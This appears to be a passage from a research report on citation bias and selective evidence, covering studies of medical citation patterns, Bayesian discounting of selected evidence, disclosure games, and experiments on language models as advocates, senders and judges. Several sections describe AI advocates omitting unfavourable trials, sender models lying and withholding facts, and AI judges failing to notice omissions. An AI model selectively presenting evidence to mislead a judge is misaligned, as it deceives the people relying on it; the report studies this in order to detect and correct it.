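Leng's counts can also be converted into favourability gaps, the measure used above for the Swiss court summaries. Only the Oslo trial is favourable. A group of 28 reviews could have cited the three unfavourable trials 84 times in total, and a group of 17 could have cited them 51 times.

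| Position of the reviews | Share that cited Oslo | Share of possible citations to the other three trials | Favourability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive (28) | 100% | 11% | 0.89 |
| Neutral (17) | 100% | 57% | 0.43 |
| Unsupportive (17) | 71% | 51% | 0.20 |

Even the reviews that opposed the diet cited the favourable trial, Oslo, at a higher rate than the unfavourable trials. Three of these reviews cited only Oslo and disagreed with its author about what it showed. Oslo was the only trial with statistically significant results, which may have made it better known. A higher citation rate for favourable trials can therefore come from a study's prominence. The gap in the supportive reviews is notable mainly because it is much larger than in the other groups.

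Citation totals would have hidden the pattern. The Oslo trial alone received 57 citations and the other three trials received 64 combined, which looks like an even split if the number of trials is overlooked. The totals also do not show that different reviewers were reading different evidence.

Leng could not determine whether reviewers' opinions shaped their choice of citations or the reverse. Some reviewers may have favoured the diet and left out the trials that did not support it. Others may have known only the Oslo trial, perhaps because they had copied their references from earlier reviews, and reasonably concluded that the diet worked. Both explanations lead to a supportive review with one citation. The size of the literature does not explain the omissions, since there were only four trials to find, and citation did not improve over the 16 years.

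### Stroke trials of tPA

Misemer, Platts-Mills and Jones (2016), in *Citation bias favoring positive clinical trials of thrombolytics for acute ischemic stroke*, compared how often other articles cited trials of the clot-dissolving drug tPA. The eight trials that qualified came from a 2014 review by Cochrane, an organisation that conducts systematic reviews of medical research. They classed a trial as positive if its main outcome significantly favoured the drug, neutral if there was no significant difference, and negative if the main outcome favoured the control group or the trial stopped early over safety.

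| Result | Trials | Patients | Total citations | Mean citations per trial per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2 | 1,445 | 9,080 | 333 |
| Neutral | 4 | 4,556 | 4,847 | 96 |
| Negative | 2 | 755 | 1,096 | 35 |

The positive tPA trials were cited about 3.5 times as often as the neutral ones and 9.5 times as often as the negative ones. The positive trials enrolled 21% of the patients but received 60% of the citations, so someone who learned about tPA by following citations would have come across them far more often than their share of the patients warranted.

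Trial size does not explain the difference. The largest trial, IST-3, enrolled 3,035 patients, found no significant benefit on its main outcome and received 104 citations a year. ECASS III, which had a positive result, enrolled 821 patients and received 335. The time from stroke to treatment does not explain the difference well either, because the negative ATLANTIS B trial treated patients in nearly the same window as ECASS III and received less than a sixth as many citations a year. Seven trials of other clot-dissolving drugs showed the same order, with averages of 112, 41 and 22 citations a year.

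Misemer and colleagues did not adjust for the journal, because they thought a trial's result had probably influenced where it was published. They also did not read the citing articles. Some authors may have cited a positive trial to criticise it, and others may have cited it because it set the time limit doctors now use for treatment. The figures show which trials dominated the literature, but not whether each author who cited a positive trial had left out a negative one.

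### How citation built authority for a claim

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, followed a single claim through the literature on inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that muscle fibres in this disease produce beta amyloid, a protein that also accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures them. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and 675 citations they made when discussing it.

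Four papers, all from one laboratory, had experimental data that supported the claim. Six others had data that weakened or contradicted it. In three of these six, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibres.

The ten papers received 214 citations, and 94% went to the four supportive papers, or about 50 each, compared with about two for each critical paper. The laboratory's reputation cannot explain the gap, because the same laboratory also produced two of the six critical papers. One of those two received no citations in the laboratory's later work on the subject, even though that work made 104 citations to other papers with data on beta amyloid.

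Most papers that spread the claim had no data of their own. Greenberg calls this amplification and measured it by counting citation paths, the chains that form when one paper cites a second, which cites a third. A single much-cited review can create thousands of these paths. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold to 636, and supportive paths grew 777-fold to 220,553. Four reviews by the same research group lay on 95% of all paths. By 2007, the critical view had 21 citations and 28 paths.

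Some authors also changed what their sources had reported. One critical paper reported that three of five patients had none of the proteins in question and the other two had them in a few fibres, yet three later papers cited it as confirmation. Other authors cited a hypothesis as fact.

Greenberg had ranked the papers in the network using an algorithm like those search engines use to find influential web pages. The ten most authoritative papers included the four supportive papers and none of the six critical ones. He then ran a simulation in which every paper supporting the claim also cited the critical findings available at the time. This time, five of the six critical papers ranked as authorities too. The missing citations were therefore enough to explain the one-sided ranking.

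Greenberg did not test whether the claim was true, and he inferred what scientists believed from the citations instead of asking them. He also chose a claim he already considered important to examine, so we can't use the 94% figure to estimate how common such extreme cases are.

### How large the bias usually is

Duyx, Urlings and colleagues (2017), in *Scientific citations favor positive results*, reviewed 52 studies of citation bias. On average, articles with statistically significant results were cited 1.6 times as often as articles without them (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.8). When authors explicitly concluded that their hypothesis was supported, the ratio was 2.7 (2.0 to 3.7). The evidence of bias was strongest in biomedicine and weakest in the natural sciences. Urlings and colleagues counted 29 of the 52 studies as finding bias, 12 as having mixed results and 11 as finding none.

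The tPA and beta amyloid cases are therefore extreme. In the bisphenol A network, positive studies were about 1.5 times as likely to be cited as negative ones, whether Urlings and colleagues coded them by statistical significance or by the authors' conclusion. Who wrote a study mattered more than its result. Authors were about five times as likely to cite their own work as other people's, and about three times as likely to cite the best-known authors as the least known.

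Urlings and colleagues also tested whether authors preferred to cite publications that agreed with their own, and found no sign that they did (odds ratio 1.06, interval 0.79 to 1.42). Authors on both sides apparently favoured positive studies slightly, unlike the reviewers of fat-controlled diets, whose citations depended strongly on their position.

The evidence is weaker still in *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water and childhood asthma* (Duyx, Urlings and colleagues, 2017), which analyzed a network of 36 articles. Articles that concluded swimming was linked to asthma received 42% of their potential citations, and articles that concluded it was not received 32%. The odds ratio was 1.8, with an interval of 1.1 to 2.9, after adjusting for whether the article had data of its own. When Duyx and colleagues classified articles by their data instead of their stated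 conclusions, the ratio fell to 1.4 and the interval included 1.

The two codings differ because authors sometimes drew conclusions that their data did not support. In this literature, authors interpreted 40% of the negative results as positive and none of the positive results as negative. Anyone who codes trials of treatment X from their abstracts could therefore count some unfavourable trials as favourable.

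Duyx and colleagues suggest that bias was weak here because the field was small and had active researchers on both sides. Sixteen articles supported the link, ten rejected it and ten were mixed or unclear. Reviewers of fat-controlled diets cited selectively even though their literature was also small, so having active opponents may matter more than size. The estimate of bias also depended on which articles were included. When the researchers left out the articles without data and two studies of unusual design, positive articles had about three times as many citations as negative ones.

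Citing positive studies more often would be reasonable if they were better studies. Kivimäki, Batty and colleagues (2014), in *Don't Let the Truth Get in the Way of a Good Story*, checked this for seven studies of work stress and heart disease. Each 10% increase in the reported excess risk was associated with 16.5 more citations in Scopus. The most-cited study, which Kivimäki himself had led, had the lowest quality score of the six that had scores, and the two least-cited studies shared the highest. Seven studies are only enough for an illustration, but according to Gøtzsche, the 52-study review also found no relation between research quality and citation.

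Gøtzsche criticises that review for missing his own 1987 study. The reviewers had searched for "reference bias", a phrase in his title, and three of the studies they included had cited him. A careful systematic search can therefore miss a directly relevant study, and so can an auditor's reference pool.

Many omissions are unrelated to the direction of the results. Gøtzsche cites an analysis of 1,523 trial reports from 1963 to 2004, which found that the reports cited fewer than a quarter of the earlier trials on the same question. An auditor who finds that an advocate omitted an unfavourable trial therefore also needs to check how many favourable ones it omitted.

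### Studies and results that nobody reports

Citation bias affects studies that a reader could find. Publication bias and selective reporting happen earlier. Publication bias keeps whole studies out of the literature. In selective reporting, researchers publish a study but leave out some outcomes or analyses, or replace the outcome they planned to report with one that came out better.

In *The psychology of experimental psychologists* (2019), the Oxford psychologist Dorothy Bishop shows how much unpublished studies can matter. She imagines experiments that detect a real effect 80% of the time and give a false positive 5% of the time. A significant result then multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16, and a null result multiplies them by 0.20 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21. If the odds start even, three significant and three null results raise them to about 38 to 1 in favour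 of the effect. If four more null results had gone unpublished, the full record would put the odds at about 13 to 1 against it.

Selective reporting can mislead in the same way within a single study. If a researcher tests four unrelated measures and none has a real effect, the chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. A paper that reports only that measure can mislead even if all its numbers are accurate. Bishop compares this to paltering and argues that scientists tolerate it partly because people judge omissions less harshly than lies.

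*Understanding of researcher behavior is required to improve data reliability* describes a survey of 1,915 articles on markers that might predict the course of a cancer. More than 90% reported a positive finding and fewer than 1.5% were purely negative. This imbalance suggests that negative studies may be missing, but a reader cannot tell from the published literature alone how many went unpublished or how many of the markers researchers chose to test were good ones.

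Drug trials are different because readers can check publications against outside records. Companies that want to sell a drug in the United States must submit their trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the antidepressant trials in the FDA's files with those published in journals, and they updated the comparison in 2022. Researchers who register a trial also state in advance which outcomes they will measure. Members of the COMPare project checked published reports against these statements to find outcomes that researchers had dropped or added without explanation.

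Bishop reproduces a chart that follows a set of registered antidepressant trials from registration to citation. Nearly all the positive trials were published, but only about half of the null trials were. Some published reports of null trials left out unfavourable outcomes or described them in a way that made the drug look effective. Authors cited the openly negative reports less than the positive ones. Each stage removed more of the unfavourable evidence, so someone who read only the well-cited papers would have seen almost only positive results.

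In all of these studies, the researchers could detect omissions because they had an independent list of what the authors should have included. Leng used systematic searches, as did Misemer and colleagues, while Turner used the regulator's files and COMPare used registered plans. An auditor would need a registry or a regulator's files to learn about unpublished trials of treatment X.

Published results can still be hard to find. Duyx, Swaen and colleagues (2019), in *The strong focus on positive results in abstracts may cause bias*, point out that authors tend to put their positive findings in the abstract, while database searches usually cover only the title, abstract and keywords. A search for null results on treatment X could miss a trial whose abstract mentions only an improvement in sleep.

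Checking reference lists is an unreliable way to find omitted studies, because the lists may already be biased. Yet Vassar, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Citation bias in otolaryngology systematic reviews*, found that 72% of 539 systematic reviews had checked reference lists for further studies. More than half of those had used no other supplementary search, such as a search of trial registries. An auditor who looks for missing trials in the advocate's sources may miss them for the same reason.

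### Leaving out evidence without meaning to

People can cite selectively without intending to deceive. Bishop studies the genetics of children's language problems, and in her talks she used to cite three twin studies that all found a strong genetic influence. A fourth study, published in 2005, found very little sign of one. Bishop had worked with its authors and knew the result, but she left it out of her talks for a year or two. She noticed the omission only when she checked the literature for a review.

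She explains that she had formed a clear view and found it hard to remember a result that did not fit. Once she noticed the study, she examined it more critically than the other three and eventually found a plausible reason why its result differed. She also admits that she would almost certainly not have cited Greenberg's paper if he had found no citation bias.

An author can also repeat another author's selective citation without knowing it. Bishop describes a 2013 paper that presented a smaller cerebellum, a part of the brain, as a consistent finding in autism. With a quick search, she found a meta-analysis of 16 brain-imaging studies, of which five had found a larger cerebellum and one had found a smaller cerebellum. Researchers who trusted the 2013 paper could repeat its claim in good faith, and even reading all of its sources would not have led them to the studies it left out.

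Honest people can therefore produce the same one-sided list as a deliberate cherry-picker, so researchers in this field count omissions and rarely try to judge motives. Bishop could explain her omission only because she remembered knowing about the study. A reader of her slides would have seen three references and could not have told whether she had hidden the fourth study, forgotten it or never heard of it.

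### References suggested by language models

Researchers have begun to study which papers language models cite, but they have mostly looked at popularity and authorship. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examines references that ten models suggested for academic writing. Among the references that were real, the median paper had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with medians of 50 to 100 for the four fields in the study. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) also found that models preferred highly cited papers, although the papers they chose had fewer citations than the field's real landmark papers.

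A model that favours well-cited papers could reproduce citation bias indirectly. If human authors cite positive studies 1.6 times as often, the model will tend to favour positive studies even if it ignores their results. For tPA, it would probably choose the two positive trials first.

Popularity cannot be the whole explanation, though. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models from three companies random sets of thirty papers and asked them to choose up to ten. The titles and abstracts were real, but the researchers invented the authors, changed the years and hid the journals and citation counts. All eleven models still concentrated on a narrow selection of papers, and their selections overlapped, though they may have recognised some famous titles from training.

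The evidence is mixed on whether language models favour authors from particular demographic groups. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) found that GPT-4o chose too many papers by men even when men were the minority, while Claude models mostly favoured whichever gender was more common among the candidates. Instructions to avoid bias helped only slightly. *Who Gets Recommended?* found no significant differences by gender, race or country.

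None of these experiments tested whether a model prefers studies with positive results. Researchers could adapt Alemohammad and colleagues' design to test this. They could write two versions of each abstract, identical except that the treatment works in one and fails in the other, and show the model each version in half of the trials. Any difference in how often the model cited the two versions would be due to the result. Repeating the test with the model assigned a side to argue would show how much the assignment adds to that difference.

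### What carries over to AI advocates

An auditor can apply the same basic method to an AI advocate by fixing a pool of trials of treatment X, coding each by its result and counting how many of each kind the advocate cited. But a list of ten citations provides much less information than the 808 in the bisphenol A network, so a modest bias in one list will be hard to distinguish from chance.

Human authors' usual citation habits are probably a more realistic baseline for judging an advocate than perfect balance. Authors with no assigned side cite significant results about 1.6 times as often as non-significant ones, and a model searching the same literature may pick up some of that preference. A mild lean towards favourable trials is therefore weak evidence that an advocate selected trials to support its side. An inherited preference is a much less likely explanation for a lean like that of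 the supportive diet reviews, which cited the one favourable trial every time and the others 11% of the time.

Why an AI advocate cites particular studies is easier to investigate than why a human author does. Leng could not tell whether the diet reviewers had formed their opinions before or after choosing their evidence, but an AI advocate is given its position before it starts to search. An auditor can also rerun the same model with the opposite position, which nobody could have done with the diet reviewers. The model should cite much the same trials both times if it merely prefers positive or famous studies, but different ones if it selects for its side.

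AI advocates make selective citation a worse problem because they work faster than people. The citation network behind the beta amyloid claim took more than a decade to grow, so critics had time to publish contrary data, though few people cited it. An AI advocate can write a one-sided brief in minutes, and many copies can do so at once. Different models tend to choose the same papers, so a judge who consults several may mistake this overlap for independent agreement. If those briefs then go online, other models may retrieve them as sources and pass on their claims without adding data, as the reviews in Greenberg's network did.

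However, a developer can log everything an AI advocate does. Leng had only the finished reference lists, so he could not tell whether the 23 supportive reviews that cited only the Oslo trial omitted the other three knowingly or out of ignorance. A complete record of an advocate's searches would show whether those trials appeared in its results and whether it opened them.

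## How far selected evidence should move a judge, and how far it does

A judge who knows that an advocate chose its own evidence should give that evidence less weight. The size of the discount depends on how many documents the advocate found and why it showed only some of them. A judge who knows both can use probability theory to calculate the discount exactly. In experiments since the 1990s, people have usually discounted selected evidence too little, and researchers have barely begun to test whether language models do better.

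### Three documents and three conclusions

The strength of evidence is measured by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A judge multiplies the odds on the claim by this ratio, so evidence with a ratio of 4 turns even odds into 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

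Suppose each document about a claim supports it with probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, and otherwise opposes it. The documents are independent. A judge who starts at even odds sees three documents, all supporting the claim.

If somebody drew the three at random from the evidence pool, the ratio is

(0.7 ÷ 0.3)³ ≈ 12.7

and the judge should now be 93% confident in the claim.

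Suppose instead that the advocate found ten documents and had room to show only three. It can show three supporting documents whenever at least three of the ten support the claim. The probability of that is 0.998 if the claim is true and 0.617 if it is false, so the ratio is

0.998 ÷ 0.617 ≈ 1.6

and the judge should be only 62% confident. Ten documents will usually include three supporting ones even when the claim is false.

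Now suppose that the advocate found ten documents, had no limit on space and would have shown every supporting one. The judge can work out that the other seven oppose the claim. The three supporting documents cancel three of those, which leaves four opposing documents and a ratio of

(0.3 ÷ 0.7)⁴ ≈ 0.03

The judge should be about 97% confident that the claim is false, after reading three documents that all support it.

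The table repeats the last two calculations for other numbers of documents found. The judge sees the same three supporting documents in every row.

| Documents found | Ratio if the advocate could show only three | Ratio if it would have shown every supporting one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| 4 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 1.04 | 0.000007 |

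With a limit of three, the ratio falls towards 1 but never below it, so the documents are uninformative at worst. Without a limit, they can become strong evidence against the claim. A judge who knows that the advocate found ten documents, but thinks a limit was as likely as not, has to average the probabilities for the two cases before dividing. The result is 0.504 ÷ 0.442, or about 1.1, so the three documents should hardly move this judge.

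The same arithmetic applies to treatment X if each trial carries this much weight. Nine favourable trials and one unfavourable trial, drawn at random, would have a ratio of (7/3)⁸, or about 880. The smaller of the two possible pools, with 12 trials, has the same ratio, because favourable trials outnumber unfavourable ones by eight there too. In the larger pool, with 40 trials, unfavourable trials outnumber favourable ones by four, so the ratio is about 0.03. If the advocate's list came from the larger pool, a judge who took it at face value would multiply the odds by 880 when the full evidence should divide them by about 30.

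Real trials differ in size and quality, and they are not always independent. If the three documents in the example were all reports of a single trial, the ratio would be 7/3, or about 2.3, even with no selection.

### When the judge knows the selection rule

Leung (2026), in *Memory Manipulation*, derives a general formula for this kind of correction. Leung models a person who recalls some information more easily than other information, but the mathematics also applies to a judge who sees only some of the documents. The person multiplies the likelihood ratios of everything they recall by a further ratio for whatever they might not have recalled.

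In the simplest case, there is only one document. Suppose the advocate shows it to the judge 90% of the time if it supports the claim and 10% of the time if it opposes the claim. With the probabilities used above, the judge sees nothing 34% of the time when the claim is true and 66% of the time when it is false. Seeing nothing therefore lowers the judge's confidence in the claim from 50% to 34%. Seeing a supporting document raises it to 70%, and seeing an opposing one lowers it to 30%. The judge's average confidence, weighted by how often each outcome occurs, is still 50%.

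That average holds for any judge who knows the selection rule and applies Bayes' rule correctly. Selection leaves such a judge with less information but does not, on average, move their beliefs towards the advocate's side. It can still change decisions, as it did when the prosecutor doubled the conviction rate before a perfectly rational judge.

A judge can be right on average across all cases and still be wrong in a particular one. The person in Leung's model does not know how many memories went unrecalled. If the selection is strong enough, someone with many memories can become nearly certain of the wrong answer, while someone with few becomes more sceptical. Similarly, if an AI advocate has read hundreds of documents and the judge assumes it read only a dozen, the judge may correct sensibly for a dozen and still end up confidently wrong.

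### The unravelling argument

In the example without a limit, the judge treats every missing document as unfavourable. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that a judge who does this can force an advocate to disclose everything. Economists call this unravelling.

Suppose the advocate knows what share of all trials of treatment X were favourable. The share is 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and the judge considers each equally likely. The advocate can prove the true share or say nothing, and it wants the judge's estimate to be as high as possible.

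If advocates always stayed silent, the judge would estimate 50%. An advocate with 75% or 100% would do better by disclosing, so only those with 0%, 25% or 50% would stay silent. The judge would then lower the estimate for silence to 25%, the average of these three, and the advocate with 50% would disclose too. That leaves 0% and 25%, which average 12.5%, so the advocate with 25% also discloses. Only an advocate with no favourable trials has nothing to gain by disclosing, so the judge can read silence as 0%.

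The argument depends on three conditions:

- The judge knows what evidence the advocate could have.
- The judge can verify whatever the advocate discloses.
- Silence has no innocent cause, such as a failed search or the cost of disclosing.

An AI search comes closest to meeting the condition on verification, because a judge can check each cited trial. But without a trustworthy search record, the judge cannot similarly check that the advocate found nothing else.

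The judge knows much less about what evidence exists. A court may know that a company must have kept accounts, and can draw a conclusion if the company does not produce them. The judge of treatment X does not know whether there are 12 trials or 40, and so cannot tell whether any are missing.

Silence also has many innocent causes. In the treatment X example, the advocate's searches never returned most of the missing unfavourable trials. A model may also run out of searches or have a word limit. Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, note that silence becomes ambiguous when verification takes substantial resources or is sometimes unavailable. They trace the point to Ronald Dye's 1985 work.

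The five-way example shows how much an innocent explanation protects an advocate with bad news. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the advocate never learned the true share and so has nothing to disclose. Advocates who know that the share is 0% or 25% can now hide among the ignorant ones. The judge's best estimate after silence is

(0.5 × 50% + 0.1 × 0% + 0.1 × 25%) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 39%

An advocate whose figure is 50% still discloses it, because the judge would estimate 39% if the advocate stayed silent. Advocates whose figure is 0% or 25% stay silent, and the judge cannot improve on the 39% estimate without finding out whether a silent advocate had the figure.

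*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) treats all such obstacles as a single cost or benefit of disclosure that only the sender knows. In that model, uncertainty about the cost can lead senders to disclose unfavourable news systematically. The sender may therefore have included the one unfavourable trial in the list for treatment X for reasons other than candour.

Assuming the worst anyway is risky. If the advocate really found only three documents and all three support the claim, a judge who assumes it hid seven opposing ones will be 3% confident in the claim when they should be 93% confident. Suspicion helps only if the judge has some idea of what is missing, whether from a search record, a separate search or an opposing advocate.

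### People who read only one side

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) tested whether people correct for missing arguments when they know arguments are missing, in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*. In the first experiment, 137 students at San Jose State University read about six legal disputes adapted from real civil, criminal and child custody cases. Some students read a short background summary and the arguments of both sides, then voted as jurors. Others read the summary alone or the summary with one side's arguments. Everyone predicted how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff.

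The task made it easy to correct for the missing side. The instructions repeatedly reminded students with partial information that the jurors had seen more. Students also knew that the researchers had assigned them a side at random, so the arguments they read had no special status. Both sides' arguments contained no facts beyond the background summary, and a reader could fairly easily guess what the other side would argue.

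The third experiment used longer, spoken arguments. In it, 203 students watched actors play the lawyers in two civil cases, with nearly four minutes for each side. The table gives the average predictions in both experiments.

| Arguments the student saw | Predicted votes for the plaintiff, written cases | Predicted votes for the plaintiff, filmed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's only | 12.3 | 12.6 |
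| Both sides | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| Defendant's only | 9.5 | 7.7 |

Seeing one side instead of the other moved the prediction by 2.8 votes out of 20 in the written cases and by 4.9 in the filmed ones. The effect was largest when both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments. In one-sided cases, the missing arguments would have changed the prediction less.

The students also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes. In the written cases, these ranges averaged 10.4 votes for students who saw one side and 11.1 for students who saw both. The difference was similar in the filmed cases, at 7.9 against 8.6. Students who saw only one side were therefore slightly more confident, but they were no more accurate. In the written cases, predictions were off by an average of 22 percentage points for students who saw only the plaintiff's arguments and 18 points for the other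 two groups. Brenner and colleagues attribute the greater confidence to coherence, since arguments from one side fit together better than arguments from both.

Their fourth experiment tested a simple remedy on 149 students at Stanford University. All of them saw only one side of each case, but half also had to rate, before predicting, whether the other side's arguments would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The gap between predictions based on the plaintiff's arguments and those based on the defendant's was 7.1 votes without the rating and 2.7 with it.

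Their ratings help explain why. On average, students expected the missing side to be only slightly weaker than the one they read. Without the question, they had apparently not thought much about the other side. Most also knew in principle how confidence should work, since 60% expected to be more confident after seeing both sides.

A judge of an AI advocate could easily ask the same question, but it would probably help less with treatment X than it did with the legal disputes. The students could imagine the opposing lawyer's arguments from the background facts, but a judge can't work out by reflection that a trial of 600 patients found no benefit.

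### People who trust silence

Brenner and colleagues assigned the arguments at random, so nobody was hiding anything from the students. In Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, a sender with private information decided whether to disclose it to a receiver, a situation in which unravelling should occur. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what the senders withheld.

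How much senders in the experiment withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. A judge who is known to be trusting therefore gives an advocate a reason to leave more out. Receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback, and a judge who decides a disputed medical question may never learn the right answer.

#### Numbers that never come to mind

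*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) separated neglect of missing evidence from misjudgement of the sender's motives by using a computer as the sender, with a rule that participants knew exactly. The computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average of the six drawn.

Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the side of that guess, adding others only if there were fewer than three. In one round, the first number was 150, so nearly everyone guessed high. The computer next showed 110, 150 and 110. Participants could infer that the two missing numbers were below 100, and a number below 100 is 70 on average. The best estimate is

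(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) ÷ 6 = 110

Averaging the four visible numbers gives 130. A control group saw the same four numbers plus a 70 in place of each missing one, and its median estimate was 110. The group that had to infer the missing numbers had a median estimate of 120.

Enke scored each answer from 0, for a full correction, to 1, for averaging only the visible numbers. Over eight rounds, the group with missing numbers scored between 0.4 and 0.6 higher than the control group, depending on the method of analysis. Few people consistently corrected halfway. Across the main version and two variants, 60% of participants best fitted either the exactly correct rule or complete neglect. An average discount can therefore combine judges who need no help with judges who have not noticed the problem.

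Further versions of the experiment suggest that difficulty with the calculation was not the main cause:

- When the computer hid numbers at random, participants needed no correction for selection and could have counted each hidden number as 100. Many still averaged only what they saw.
- A short reminder to think about the unseen numbers cut neglect by about half.
- Neglect rose when the visible numbers were harder to average, even though participants could infer the missing value just as easily.
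- Feedback on six practice rounds, including the true answers, produced no improvement.

The effect of complexity matters for AI advocates because they can easily produce long, technical briefs. A judge working out what ten trials found may have less attention left to notice that other trials were omitted. This is a guess, because Enke's tasks involved only small sets of numbers, not documents.

Neglect also appears when people learn from each other's results. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) found strong evidence of it in an investment game where players could see others' outcomes. The bias was worse when the other players were more sophisticated.

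A judge who notices a gap may still correct too little. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) includes a receiver who fills each known gap with a neutral value. With three supporting documents at +1 and seven known gaps at 0, the average score falls from 1.0 to 0.3, which still favours the claim. If the advocate would have shown every supporting document, the gaps should count as −1, which makes the average −0.4. The neutral value is right only when the reason a document is missing is unrelated to what it says.

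### Warning people about AI advocates

Warnings make people more resistant to an AI advocate. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Each participant gave an opinion on a political topic, exchanged at least three messages with a language model instructed to change that opinion, and then gave their opinion again. The topic was housing policy in the first experiment and one of fifteen political questions in the second.

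Some participants first read a short warning that language models make honest mistakes, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present information selectively to emphasise one side. Without the warning, opinions moved an average of 8.4 points towards the model's position on a 100-point scale. The warning reduced this movement by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%) and had no detectable effect on participants' overall trust in generative AI.

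In the second experiment, some participants also learned which position the model had instructions to argue. The general warning reduced the change in opinion by 3.2 points, and the warning that also named the position reduced it by 3.5, a difference well within chance. Naming the position may have added little because the advocate's side becomes obvious once the conversation starts.

Similarly, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that people were less persuaded by ChatGPT after reading that it might be politically biased.

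Neither result shows that people discounted by the right amount. The topics had no agreed answer, so there was no correct change of opinion to compare with, and Orchinik and Rand's warning covered errors and manipulation as well as selection. A warning that halves every change also cannot be right in general. In the example with three documents, a judge who takes them at face value moves from 50% to 93%, and halving that change leaves the judge at about 71%. If the advocate found ten documents, 71% is too high if it could show only three, and much too high if it would have shown every supporting one. If the three documents were a random draw, 71% is too low.

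### Whether language models discount selected evidence

No published study appears to have tested whether language models reach the correct conclusions when told how an advocate selected its documents. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 test parts of the problem, mostly on models that newer ones have surpassed.

Combining evidence does not seem to be the main obstacle. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), models played the court in trials from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. They received the evidence in three instalments, starting with either the prosecution's or the defence's best evidence. Without any instructions on how to reason, large models roughly followed Bayes' rule, and their stated beliefs correlated moderately with calculated ones. But the models always saw all the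 evidence by the end, so they never had to allow for omissions.

Models can also take a source's motives into account, at least in simple cases. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions of people recommending a product or service, and varied how much the recommender would earn and how close the recommender was to the listener. Models that answered without extended reasoning discounted the recommendations much as people do, with a correlation above 0.9. Reasoning models matched people less closely, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.87.

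The skill did not carry over to realistic material. When Wu and colleagues used 300 sponsored advertisements from YouTube videos, the correlation between the models' judgements and those of a rational listener fell below 0.2. Prompts that drew attention to the speaker's intentions and incentives improved the match substantially. An advocate's brief on treatment X resembles the advertisements more than the simple scenarios, because the motive appears among many other details. Even a model that recognised the motive could not infer from it how many trials the advocate had found.

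#### A game with omissions

The closest existing test is the game in *Verification Required*, by Mahmud and colleagues, which uses job applications, insurance claims and used-car listings. A sender model is given 12 or 24 facts about, for example, a car. It chooses which facts to state, with a small penalty for each one it states, and can lie about them. A receiver model can check a few of the verifiable claims, then has to estimate every fact, including those the sender left out. Five models played both roles.

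The researchers measured the receiver's pessimism, meaning how far its estimates for omitted facts fell below the average it expected beforehand. They weighted the facts by importance, with weights summing to 1. In the version with 12 facts, pessimism was between 0.03 and 0.10. In the version with 24, it was between −0.02 and 0 for Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. These three models treated an omitted fact as if it were average, although senders left out a larger share of the facts in this version.

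The receivers' low pessimism may not have been a mistake. Senders paid to state each fact, which gave them an innocent reason to omit some, and they benefited when receivers were accurate about certain facts. Mahmud and colleagues did not calculate how pessimistic an ideal receiver would have been. Receivers did penalize omission somewhat. Gemini 3 Flash omitted the most facts as a sender, which made receivers more suspicious and the model less persuasive.

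Mahmud and colleagues also varied how much the receiver could verify, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. When the receiver automatically learned the truth about every stated fact, the sender largely stopped lying and revealed only favourable facts. The receiver's estimates were most accurate under this rule, so checking citations is worthwhile even though it encourages omission. But the receiver was more pessimistic about omitted facts when it could verify less. The unravelling argument implies the opposite, because silence is most suspicious when an honest sender could easily prove its case.

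A judge also has to know which way to adjust for missing evidence. In an example from the insurance game, the receiver noticed that the sender had not mentioned the patient's risk factors, took the omission as a sign of a more severe complaint, and assessed the claim too favourably.

#### Noticing what is absent

Models have trouble even noticing omissions. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tests whether they can identify text removed from a document. They performed poorly, and did worse when less was missing, but they improved substantially when placeholders marked the gaps.

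*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) finds the same weakness in models that check AI-written clinical notes. A panel reviewing the judges' suspected errors upheld 32.2% of the wrong doses and 24.6% of the fabrications, but only 6.1% of the omissions. A judge can quote a wrong dose from the note but has no text to quote for an omission. When the researchers let an automated search rewrite the judge's instructions, the version it selected had the judge go through a list of items and check that each was present.

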